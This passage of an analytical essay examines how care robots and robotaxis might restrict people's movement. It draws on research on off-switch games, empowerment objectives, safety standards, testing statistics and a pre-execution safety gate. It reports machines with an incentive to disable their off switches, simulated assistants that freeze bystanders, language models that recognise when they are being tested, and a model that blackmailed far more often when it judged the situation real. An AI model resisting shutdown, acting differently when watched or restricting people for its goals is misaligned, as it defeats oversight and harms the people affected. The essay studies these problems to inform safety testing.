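A deeper limitation of the game is that the person's decision matters only as information. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) argues that controlling a tool is usually good but that controlling another person is ethically problematic. If he is right, an override is ethically problematic even when the machine correctly judges what she would prefer. Designers could represent this by adding, say, 2 points whenever the machine lets the person decide. The limit then becomes 1 − p + 0.2, which is 0.45 at 75% confidence, so the robot would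 defer to the resident with dementia as well.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

The car in the example started with values for p and e, but a care robot would have to learn what a resident wants, partly from her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates a person's preferences from her orders and then does whatever the estimate favours.

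They proved that if she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, a robot with a correct model of her does better on average by sometimes disobeying. The more error-prone she is, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the robot takes longer to gain it because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model of the person's preferences is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated people whose preferences depended on several features of each action, and gave some robots models with too few features and others models with too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that just followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than the one that always obeyed.

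Suppose the pill robot's model of the woman in the doorway covers warmth, meals and falls, but not company. She tells it to move so that she can see her neighbour. Under this model, going out would be her best choice only if she enjoyed being cold or falling over, so the software treats her order as a mistake. A model that also included company and bird-watching could explain the order, even if she has no interest in birds.

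Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model can't explain too many of the orders, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this helped the robots whose models lacked features without making the others worse.

They advise building robots that err on the side of obedience until the models are better. A car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in the snow, they write, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. For freedom of movement, it also matters who gives the orders, because an obedient robot will keep a woman indoors if her daughter tells it to.

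### A machine that is sure of the wrong thing

People need a stop button most when the software is faulty, but the same fault may remove the machine's reason to obey the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an example in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky action's actual value.

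In one machine out of ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human's orders reveal about θ. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine still calculates a higher value for carrying on. Across all machines, the error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the best outcome gains only 2.

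If designers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command, the human can get 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. It should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

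A robotaxi could have this problem without a typing error. Suppose driving on is right only 60% of the time, but the software estimates 99%. The limit on the passenger's error rate is then 1%, so the car overrides a passenger who errs 10% of the time. It calculates that driving on is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 8.9, but the real values are 2 and 5.

Later work adds more conditions. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot serving humans who make mistakes will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about their preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine may have an incentive to bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows only part of the situation. For example, a passenger who says stop may not have seen the lorry that the car's rear sensors have detected, though the car could tell him about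 it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. If the machine has another way to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch and find out before deciding what to do. For example, a care robot might stop a resident from leaving while it waited for her daughter to answer a message.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about machines that treat a shutdown as evidence of a person's preferences. Milli considers this a feature, while Carey considers it a bug. Carey's position is safer for someone who wants to leave, because she shouldn't have to change a machine's estimate of her preferences to get through a door. Nyholm distinguishes direct control, such as turning a steering wheel, from indirect control, such as giving instructions to a willing chauffeur. A machine that defers to a person gives her only indirect control, whereas a mechanical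 door handle gives her direct control.

### Keeping a person's options open

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani avoid having to work out what the person wants. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), they propose that a robot should preserve or increase a person's empowerment, which roughly measures how many different futures she could bring about. Formally:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

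A is a sequence of actions she could take, and S is what she would perceive at the end of it. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits one can learn about A from S. The maximum is taken over all the ways she might choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do rather than what she will do. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can reach.

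Suppose the woman at her front door could reach eight places in the next five minutes, four inside her flat and four outside. She then has 3 bits of empowerment. With the robot in the doorway, she can reach only the four places inside, so she has 2 bits. If the robot holds her so that nothing she does makes any difference, she has none. A robot that let her past at random would also lower her empowerment, because she couldn't predict whether an attempt to leave would succeed.

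In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser stops a person from crossing a room but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so they can cross. It is low when the robot stands right beside them, because the robot is then in their way. The programmers didn't have to write separate rules for protecting people and keeping out of their way.

A short restraint can still increase empowerment later. The woman in the traffic example hasn't noticed a lorry and has a 30% chance of being hit. Suppose that a minute from now she will have 4 bits of empowerment if she is unhurt and 0 if the lorry hits her, so letting her go gives an average of 2.8 bits. Holding her for three seconds gives 0 bits while she is held and 4 afterwards. A robot that looks a minute ahead holds her, then lets go when the lorry has passed, because holding her any longer would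 only lower her empowerment. If the lorry is two seconds away and the robot looks only one second ahead, it doesn't hold her.

If the robot looks much further ahead, there is again an argument for restricting her now to protect her autonomy later. Suppose she would lose 2 bits a day for 90 days if she broke her hip, and 2 bits for one day if she stayed in on an icy evening instead of seeing her neighbour. If going out carries a 1% risk of breaking her hip, the average loss is 1.8 bits, which is less than the 2 she would lose by staying in, so the robot lets her go. At 2% the average loss is 3.6 bits, and it keeps her in. But somebody else chose how far ahead the robot looks, and if they had chosen 30 days, the average loss at 2% would be 1.2 bits and it would let her go.

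In *Why empowering robots is the key to working with them*, Salge told Hastings that people don't want to be "oppressively protected by robots". A robot that looks only a short time ahead is less likely to protect people this way, and Salge and Polani think their method is best suited to immediate consequences anyway.

Empowerment also ignores what the options are worth to anyone. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that it has no clear connection to people's ability to achieve goals. They start instead from C, roughly the probability that a person would achieve a possible goal, with a discount for delay. They take account of the mistakes people make and combine the goals like this:

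Power = log₂ Σ C²

The sum runs over all the goals she might have. Squaring C gives more weight to reliable options. A woman who can certainly reach either of two places has 1 bit. If she can reach any of four places, but only with a lift service that turns up half the time, she has 0 bits, because log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0. That fits how people feel about unreliable transport. But the measure gives equal weight to visiting a friend and going to the bins, because Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to guess which goals she has. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the experiments to a later one.

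*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing assistants, which complete predictable text and leave the important decisions to the human. Similarly, a care robot could fetch a resident's walking frame and open the door, then let her decide where to go.

### People the robot isn't serving

A robot that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant helping a user while a bystander tried to get around the same five-by-five grid. In each of 400 generated layouts of walls and boxes, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random.

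| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants parked on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander shut in a corner because opening the way didn't help the user. When assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, they did so repeatedly if the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistants had less reason to freeze anyone, perhaps because their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

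The freezing looks like a small simulated case of restricting someone as a means to another goal. The researchers gave the assistant the ability to freeze someone, but its training rewarded only what happened to the user. The percentages don't carry over to a care home, where corridors are longer and people complain. But the same incentive could arise there. For example, a robot might clear a path for one resident by pushing a laundry trolley in front of another's door.

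Yang and colleagues also tried adding the two people's empowerment together. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Heitzig and Potham would go further and give the most weight to whoever has the least power, which in a care home would often be the person who can't get out of bed.

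### A flat rule at the kerb

Designers could instead add a constraint that forbids the robot ever to hold or block anyone. One way to build it is to rank scores by priority instead of adding them together. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this for shutdown commands. Safety scores first limit the machine's options, and the machine then selects among the remaining ones by how well they do the task. A ban on restraint built this way needs no estimate of p or e and no time horizon, and a resident can know in advance what the robot will do.

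Asimov's first law, from his science fiction, forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so it could require a robot to restrain a person rather than defer to them. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* reports the criticism that such laws are not specific or sensitive enough for modern robots.

The flat rule does badly when the woman is about to step in front of the lorry. The robot can shout, flash its lights and signal to the driver, but if none of that works, it has to let her take a 30% chance of being hit. A purely obedient robot does no better if she told it that morning never to touch her.

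Under the off-switch calculation, the robot would hold her, because she hasn't seen the lorry and there is no time to ask. Once the robot has told her about the lorry, she is informed, and if she asks to be let go, the robot should release her. But if it rates her at e = 0.3 because she has dementia, it may keep holding her, and do the same at every kerb where it is 75% sure of danger. The empowerment calculation handles this case better because it gives the robot a reason to hold her and then a reason to let go, without using her diagnosis.

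How much harm the flat rule does depends on how often such emergencies happen. Suppose a resident walks up to a kerb 500 times a year and would step into danger once, and the robot's detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not she is in danger. The robot would grab her about once with good reason and five times without. Many people would accept that to avoid a 30% chance of being hit by a lorry, provided that the robot let go immediately and didn't pull her over. In the earlier indoor example, the robot blocked the resident needlessly ten times for every time it was justified, the harm at stake was usually smaller, and the robot could offer an arm instead. So a flat rule makes sense inside the home, with a narrow exception beside a road. Since few care robots go near a road, most could follow the rule without the exception.

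A robotaxi can't have an absolute rule against keeping people inside, because it keeps them inside whenever it is moving. The closest equivalent is to end the trip whenever the passenger asks, as in the motorway example. The car then doesn't need to estimate how often its passenger is wrong. If the passenger has mistaken the street for his own, the car can tell him, and he can choose to stay in or walk home.

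## What testing and quality control can catch

If a robotaxi company promises that its cars will end a trip whenever the passenger asks, someone has to check that they do. Engineers start with hazard analysis, which means listing the ways a product could hurt someone. They test for those hazards in simulation and then in supervised trials. After release, the company collects incident reports and recalls the product if the reports show a dangerous defect. For software, a recall usually means sending out an update.

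Testing and quality control depend on the hazard list. If the list omits "the car keeps a passenger inside after he asks to get out", nobody writes a test for it and the incident form has no box for it. The company could then confine passengers every week without any of these incidents appearing in its safety record.

### Getting onto the hazard list

Engineers usually rank hazards by severity and likelihood. ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for machine safety, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. Suppose the pill robot's makers rate severity from 0 to 4 and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and test for every hazard that scores at least 6. The robot tipping over onto someone might score 3 × 2 = 6, so they test for it. Standing in a doorway all evening injures nobody, so its severity is 0 and its score is 0 even if it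 happens every night.

If the makers listed the blocked doorway as a fire risk instead, it would score only 4 × 1 = 4, because a fire on the same evening is so unlikely. It would be better to rate lost freedom on its own scale, with perhaps 1 for a minute's delay and 3 for a whole evening. A robot that often blocks people all evening would then score 3 × 5 = 15, well above the score for tipping over.

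Testers also need an entry they can act out, such as "A resident who has asked the robot to move can't get through the doorway within ten seconds." This includes a person, a request and a time limit, so someone with a stopwatch can check it, whereas "Robot fails to respect autonomy" is too vague.

### What the standards cover

The main safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482. Its first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It excludes medical devices, which usually include patient hoists and powered wheelchairs. According to ISO's *Robotics*, the second edition was a final draft in June 2026. A webinar advertisement from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may be out by now.

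An earlier draft of that edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has headings for power failure, mental stress, and autonomous decisions and actions. It has none for confinement or blocking. A manufacturer could put a blocked doorway under autonomous decisions, and BSI, the British standards body, lists "incorrect" autonomous decisions among the hazards to assess. But a manufacturer that programmed the robot to block unsteady residents won't consider that decision incorrect. The draft also drops the requirements for robots that carry people, so it wouldn't cover a robot that carried someone to the wrong room.

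The term "restraint-type" robot, which appears in connection with the 2014 edition, means a robot that people wear, such as an exoskeleton, according to iTeh Standards' *Robots and robotic devices*. It does not refer to restricting people's freedom of movement.

A companion document from ISO (2020) describes test methods, including tests of contact force and of endurance under heat, humidity and vibration. Manufacturers choose tests based on their own risk assessment, so they don't test for hazards they never listed.

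BSI notes that ISO 13482 doesn't cover ethical issues. BS 8611, a British guide that Winfield helped to draft, fills part of this gap. It treats damage to psychological or social well-being as harm, and it encourages designers to assess ethical hazards, such as deception and loss of privacy, much as they would assess physical ones. The blocked doorway would then no longer have a severity of 0. But BS 8611 is guidance, so a manufacturer can ignore it.

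The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is binding and due to apply from January 2027, comes closest to naming confinement as a hazard. Makers must prevent a machine from enclosing a person inside it or, if that is impossible, give the person a way to summon help. This requirement doesn't cover a robot that traps someone in her flat by blocking the doorway, because she isn't inside the machine. Ordinary cars come under separate rules. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) complain in *Embodied AI* that the overlap between this regulation and the EU's AI Act creates "confusing and tangled requirements". They recommend mandatory testing and certification for AI systems that act in the physical world.

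ISO 21448 covers automated cars that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known, then try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazards. This method is well suited to finding faults in a car's reasoning. But the standard uses the car industry's definition of harm, which again means injury, so a car that safely drives a passenger past his stop may not count as hazardous.

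The American standard UL 4600 requires a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe. The company has to defend its list of hazards as well as its test results. An assessor who thought of wrongful confinement could therefore object if it was missing from the list. US federal law doesn't require companies to follow either standard.

### How many clean trips it takes

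Suppose a company does list wrongful confinement and wants to show that it is very rare. If each trip has a probability r of ending in one, the chance of n trips in a row without any is:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance is 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rn has to be about 3, which gives:

r ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n trips would happen less than 5% of the time. To show a rate below one per million trips, a company therefore needs about three million trips without a single wrongful confinement. If one does occur, the company needs more trips to support the same claim:

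| Wrongful confinements seen | Trips needed to show a rate below one per million | Time needed at 15 million trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 10 weeks |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 16 weeks |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 22 weeks |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 27 weeks |

Waymo made about 15 million trips in 2025, so a large operator can collect this much evidence in a few months. But the evidence has to come from trips with paying passengers, because no supervised trial is that big. A start-up with 20 cars, each making 20 trips a day, would need more than 20 years.

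Care robots need less evidence if the target is more modest. To show that something happens less than once in a given period, testers generally need about three such periods without an event. So to show that a robot wrongly blocks its resident less than once a year, a maker could run one robot for three years or 36 robots for a month. Frequent errors are much easier to find. If someone counted the needless blocks by the robot described earlier, which made ten a week, they would almost certainly find the problem in the first week.

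The calculation assumes that trips are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose a server fault like the one suspected in Wuhan strands a fleet once a year on average. The company would have about an 82% chance of seeing no such fault in the ten weeks it takes to complete three million trips, so it would learn very little about its servers from a clean record. For a fault that affects every car at once, it should count weeks of operation rather than trips.

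The company also has to notice each event. If only one in ten confined passengers reports the event, three million trips without a report show only that the rate is below ten per million.

### What an update does to the evidence

Clean trips are evidence about the software version that drove them, and an update might fix one error but introduce another. A small change to a penalty or threshold in the software can change what the car does in situations the engineers never considered. If a company with 15 million trips a year updates its software every four weeks, each version makes about 1.15 million trips. Even if all of them are clean, the upper bound on that version's error rate is 2.6 per million trips.

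The older trips still have some value, because most of the software usually stays the same. If an update changes only how the car recognises traffic cones, the evidence about its door locks should still hold. Engineers can also replay recorded trips in simulation with the new software. But if the passenger sat quietly until his destination, testers can't learn from the recording how the car would have responded if he had asked to get out. They have to add that request themselves, at many points in the trip.

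American regulators have met the same problem when exempting driverless cars from ordinary vehicle standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that a single set of conditions for a car's whole lifespan is often impractical because driving software keeps changing. The agency now attaches conditions that it can revise as the software develops. That is sensible, but NHTSA should also ask for new evidence when a company makes a major change.

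### Incidents that nobody has to report

In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. Before then, it learned about such crashes from news reports, the police or companies that volunteered the information. In June 2025, the agency narrowed the order by removing types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up.

The order doesn't cover cases where a passenger can't get out of a car but there is no crash. The Waymo that circled an Arizona car park and the one that sped through roadworks with a couple inside didn't hit anything, and the public learned about both from passengers. The Los Angeles Times reports that robotaxi companies don't publish figures on emergencies during rides. A count of stopped cars, like the one Waymo gave California after the San Francisco blackout, helps a little, but it doesn't show how many had passengers who wanted to leave.

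Companies could easily report more. A robotaxi's software can record when a passenger asks to get out and when the door opens. Regulators could require companies to report any delay longer than five minutes and the reason for it. A care robot could record each time it stood in someone's way, for how long, and whether the person had asked it to move.

Recalls might not cover every case of confinement either. US law defines vehicle safety mainly as protection against unreasonable risks of accidents, and of death or injury in them, although it also covers the safety of vehicles that aren't moving. A door that won't open in a burning car is clearly a safety defect, but a fault that traps passengers for an hour in comfort might not be.

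In a letter to companies developing driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failures a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses. He gave the companies until the end of the month to meet the agency and present their solutions, and warned that NHTSA would continue to use its enforcement powers.

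The letter addressed the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) considers the obvious target to be Waymo, which then had driverless cars in 11 US cities. Morrison was concerned with delays to emergency crews and didn't mention passengers whom the cars had trapped or carried past their stops. A car that blocks an ambulance does, however, also restrict the movement of the patient inside.

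NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces that the agency has also started developing performance standards for automated cars and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the guidance will cover remote assistance, among other topics, and a bill in Congress would require emergency hotlines. The guidance would be a good place to set a maximum wait for passengers who press the help button. On 30 July, NHTSA also allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, so many of the cars may be on the road before the rules are ready.

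### Safeguards an inspector can try

Some protections don't require millions of trips to test. After several children died in car boots in 1998, American regulators required new cars to have a release inside the boot, starting in 2001. An inspector can open the boot, look for the handle and pull it, without regulators having to estimate how often people get trapped there.

Robotaxis could have a mechanical release on every door, which an inspector can test by disconnecting the battery and asking someone with weak hands to get out in the dark. The car would also have to protect passengers who try to open a door at speed, perhaps by slowing down as soon as someone touches the release. China has adopted rules that require car doors to have mechanical releases inside and out, and they are due to take effect in January 2027.

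A safeguard like this greatly reduces the number of clean trips a company needs. Suppose it shows with 30,000 clean trips that its cars wrongly keep a passenger inside on fewer than one trip in 10,000. It then shows with 300 successful trials that the mechanical release fails less than once in 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, fewer than one trip in a million ends with a passenger who can't get out:

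(3 / 30,000) × (3 / 300) = 1 / 1,000,000

The combined claim is a little less certain than 95%, because either bound could be wrong. Whether the two failures are independent matters more. A dead battery could both stop the car and disable an electric door release, but it wouldn't affect a cable release. Even a working release doesn't help much if the car has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway.

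Passengers need a control that makes the car pull over somewhere safe. Testers can press it at a few hundred random points and time how long it takes them to get out onto a pavement. They should also check how the software handles the request. If the planner weighs it against completing the trip, 300 successful tests don't guarantee that the car will stop the next time. If the request cancels the trip regardless of the planner's scores, the planner only has to choose where to stop.

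An inspector can call the help line, preferably without warning, to test whether passengers can reach a human. A line with an average wait of ten seconds may still fail during a blackout, so the company should repeat the test after cutting the connection to a hundred parked cars at once, with a person in each trying to call.

Care robots need limits on force. When ISO published the 2014 edition of its standard, there were no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from collisions and other impacts. But a limit that prevents injury doesn't necessarily let a person get away. A grip of 60 newtons, roughly the weight of a six-kilogram bag, might leave no bruise and still be too strong for a frail woman to break. The 2024 draft defines a low-power wearable robot as one that its user can overpower. Designers could apply the same idea to any robot that might stand in a doorway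 or hold someone's arm, and test whether the weakest person likely to use it can overpower it.

A stop button is also easy to inspect, but it isn't always a safe way to free someone. Humanoid robots must keep balancing and can fall over when their power is cut, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. If such a robot were holding a resident, it could fall on her. ISO is developing a standard for balancing robots in industrial use only, which it hopes to publish around May 2028. A balancing care robot would need a separate release command that makes it open its hands and step back.

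### Checking a plan before it runs

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, a program that checks a language-model planner's commands and plans. It works in six stages:

1. A language model looks for hazards in the command itself, then in the surroundings, then in what the robot knows about the person. At each level it considers physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes 12 combinations. It must also list important facts that it doesn't know.
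2. The software matches each hazard to a template that a human has written, with conditions for preventing it.
3. A gate with fixed rules authorises the command, rejects it or asks for more information. It rejects severe hazards that nothing can prevent, and it won't authorise a hazard that has no template.
4. If the gate authorises the command, the software combines the templates into a "contract" for the task. The contract contains conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that stop the robot.
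5. The planner writes a plan, and a logic program checks every step against the contract before the robot moves.
6. While the robot works, a monitor keeps checking the contract and halts the robot if it breaks a condition.

A contract to protect a resident's movement might require that her walking frame always stay within her reach, that she agree before the robot moves it, and that the robot get out of the doorway whenever she approaches. The plan described earlier, in which the robot wheels her frame into the next room before bringing her pills, would then fail at stage five.

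Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 commands, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones. They compared SafeGate with two other safety systems and with two language models that judged each command directly.

| Method | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
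| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

The first column matters most for freedom of movement. Gemini 2.5 Flash authorised only 10 of the 83 safe commands, so a person who needed such a robot's help to get out of bed would often not get it. SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so breaking the judgement into stages apparently made the same model authorise far more safe commands without letting any unsafe ones through. SafeGate held up six safe commands, asking a question about four and rejecting two.

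These results are good, but the test was small. By the 3/n rule, no failures in 100 unsafe commands is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%. The team also wrote both the templates and the benchmark, which probably favoured their system. In 30 simulated household scenes, all of them hazardous, SafeGate blocked every task. RoboGuard authorised 28 of them, mostly because its rules had been written in advance for more obvious dangers, while the dangers here came from missing information or from what would happen after the task. The team also tried SafeGate on a physical robot but reported no success rates.

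SafeGate wasn't designed to prevent wrongful restrictions. Its psychological hazards include intimidation and loss of dignity, which might cover a blocked doorway, but only if the language model in the first stage classified the blocked doorway as a hazard. If it did and no template existed, the software would prompt the user to create one, and in a care home that user might be the manager who wants fewer residents in the corridors.

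The monitor could itself restrict people's movement, because once it has halted the robot, it rejects every further action. If the robot breaks a condition while standing in a doorway, it stays there, much as a robotaxi that makes a safe stop can leave its passenger on an elevated road. For some violations, the contract should therefore require the robot to back away before it stops.

### Malfunctions

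Testing is best at finding malfunctions because the designers have already specified what each part should do. A machine can open and close a latch 100,000 times, and engineers can put a robot in a hot, damp chamber or shake it until something breaks. They can also cause failures deliberately by unplugging a sensor, draining the battery or cutting the data link, then check whether a person can still leave.

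Failures of a whole service are harder to test. A company can't shut down a city's mobile network for a test, and a trial with ten cars won't reveal a queue that forms only with a thousand. Simulated load tests can reveal that queue if the engineers make the right assumptions about demand. In San Francisco, Waymo would have had to anticipate most of its cars requesting help at the same time.

Component tests also miss faults that develop as the robot ages or after a carer cleans it with the wrong liquid. Regular inspections can catch some of these. A care home that tests its fire alarm every week could test the robot's release command on the same day.

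### Faulty reasoning

A scenario test finds an error in reasoning only if someone stages the situation that triggers it. Suppose ten features of a scene matter, such as the lighting, the person's gait and what the person is carrying, and each has four possible values. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of values, so they could reveal that the robot mistakes an umbrella for a stick in dim light. But if it makes this mistake only when the person is also wearing a long coat, those tests could easily miss it.

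Simulation can cover many more combinations of conditions than real-world trials can, but only conditions that the designers included. Real use also involves conditions they left out, so supervised trials should include ordinary days and people who walk steadily and want to leave, as well as staged dangers.

Once someone finds a scenario that causes trouble, the company can test every later version on it. This prevents exact repeats better than it prevents similar failures. Waymo updated its software after its construction-zone recall, but some of its cars later drove into another freeway closure.

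If a robot's makers give too little importance to a resident's freedom to go out in the evening, the robot will pass every test even though it stops her from leaving, because stopping her is what its specification requires. To find this error, a reviewer must examine the priorities in the specification, or residents must be able to complain to someone with the power to change them.

### Instrumental restriction

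To show whether a machine would restrict someone in order to reach a goal, a test must give the machine both a way to do it and something to gain. A simulated flat without a phone can't reveal that a robot would put the phone on a high shelf. A trial that lasts one afternoon gives the robot little reason to restrict anyone, since the benefit in the earlier example grew with each day the door stayed locked.

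If engineers wrote the planner, they can check for an incentive to restrict people before the behaviour appears. They can read the planner's objective and list of options, then calculate whether any restriction scores better than leaving the person free, as in the locked-door example.

A language-model planner has no such table, so testers have to compare its behaviour under different conditions. They could simulate the same month twice, once with an instruction to minimise falls and once without. If the robot locks the door on 12 nights with the instruction and on none without it, the instruction is the likely cause. If it still locks the door on 11 nights without the instruction, something else is probably the main cause. Testers would need to repeat both simulations many times, because the model's behaviour varies from run to run.

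Such a comparison is misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues in effect gave models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, concludes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

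There is also some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. What a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour, and this model is more than a year old. The evidence also comes from text rather than from robots. But a fictional company's emails are probably no easier to recognise as a test than a simulated flat with floating furniture.

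The 3/n rule doesn't help here because it assumes the tests resemble real use. If a planner leaves the door open whenever it detects a simulation, three million simulated evenings without a failure don't show how it will behave in a real flat. Testers can make simulations more realistic and keep checking real robots after release, using records of the plans each robot considered. A mechanical handle on the front door lets a resident open it even if the tests missed a problem.
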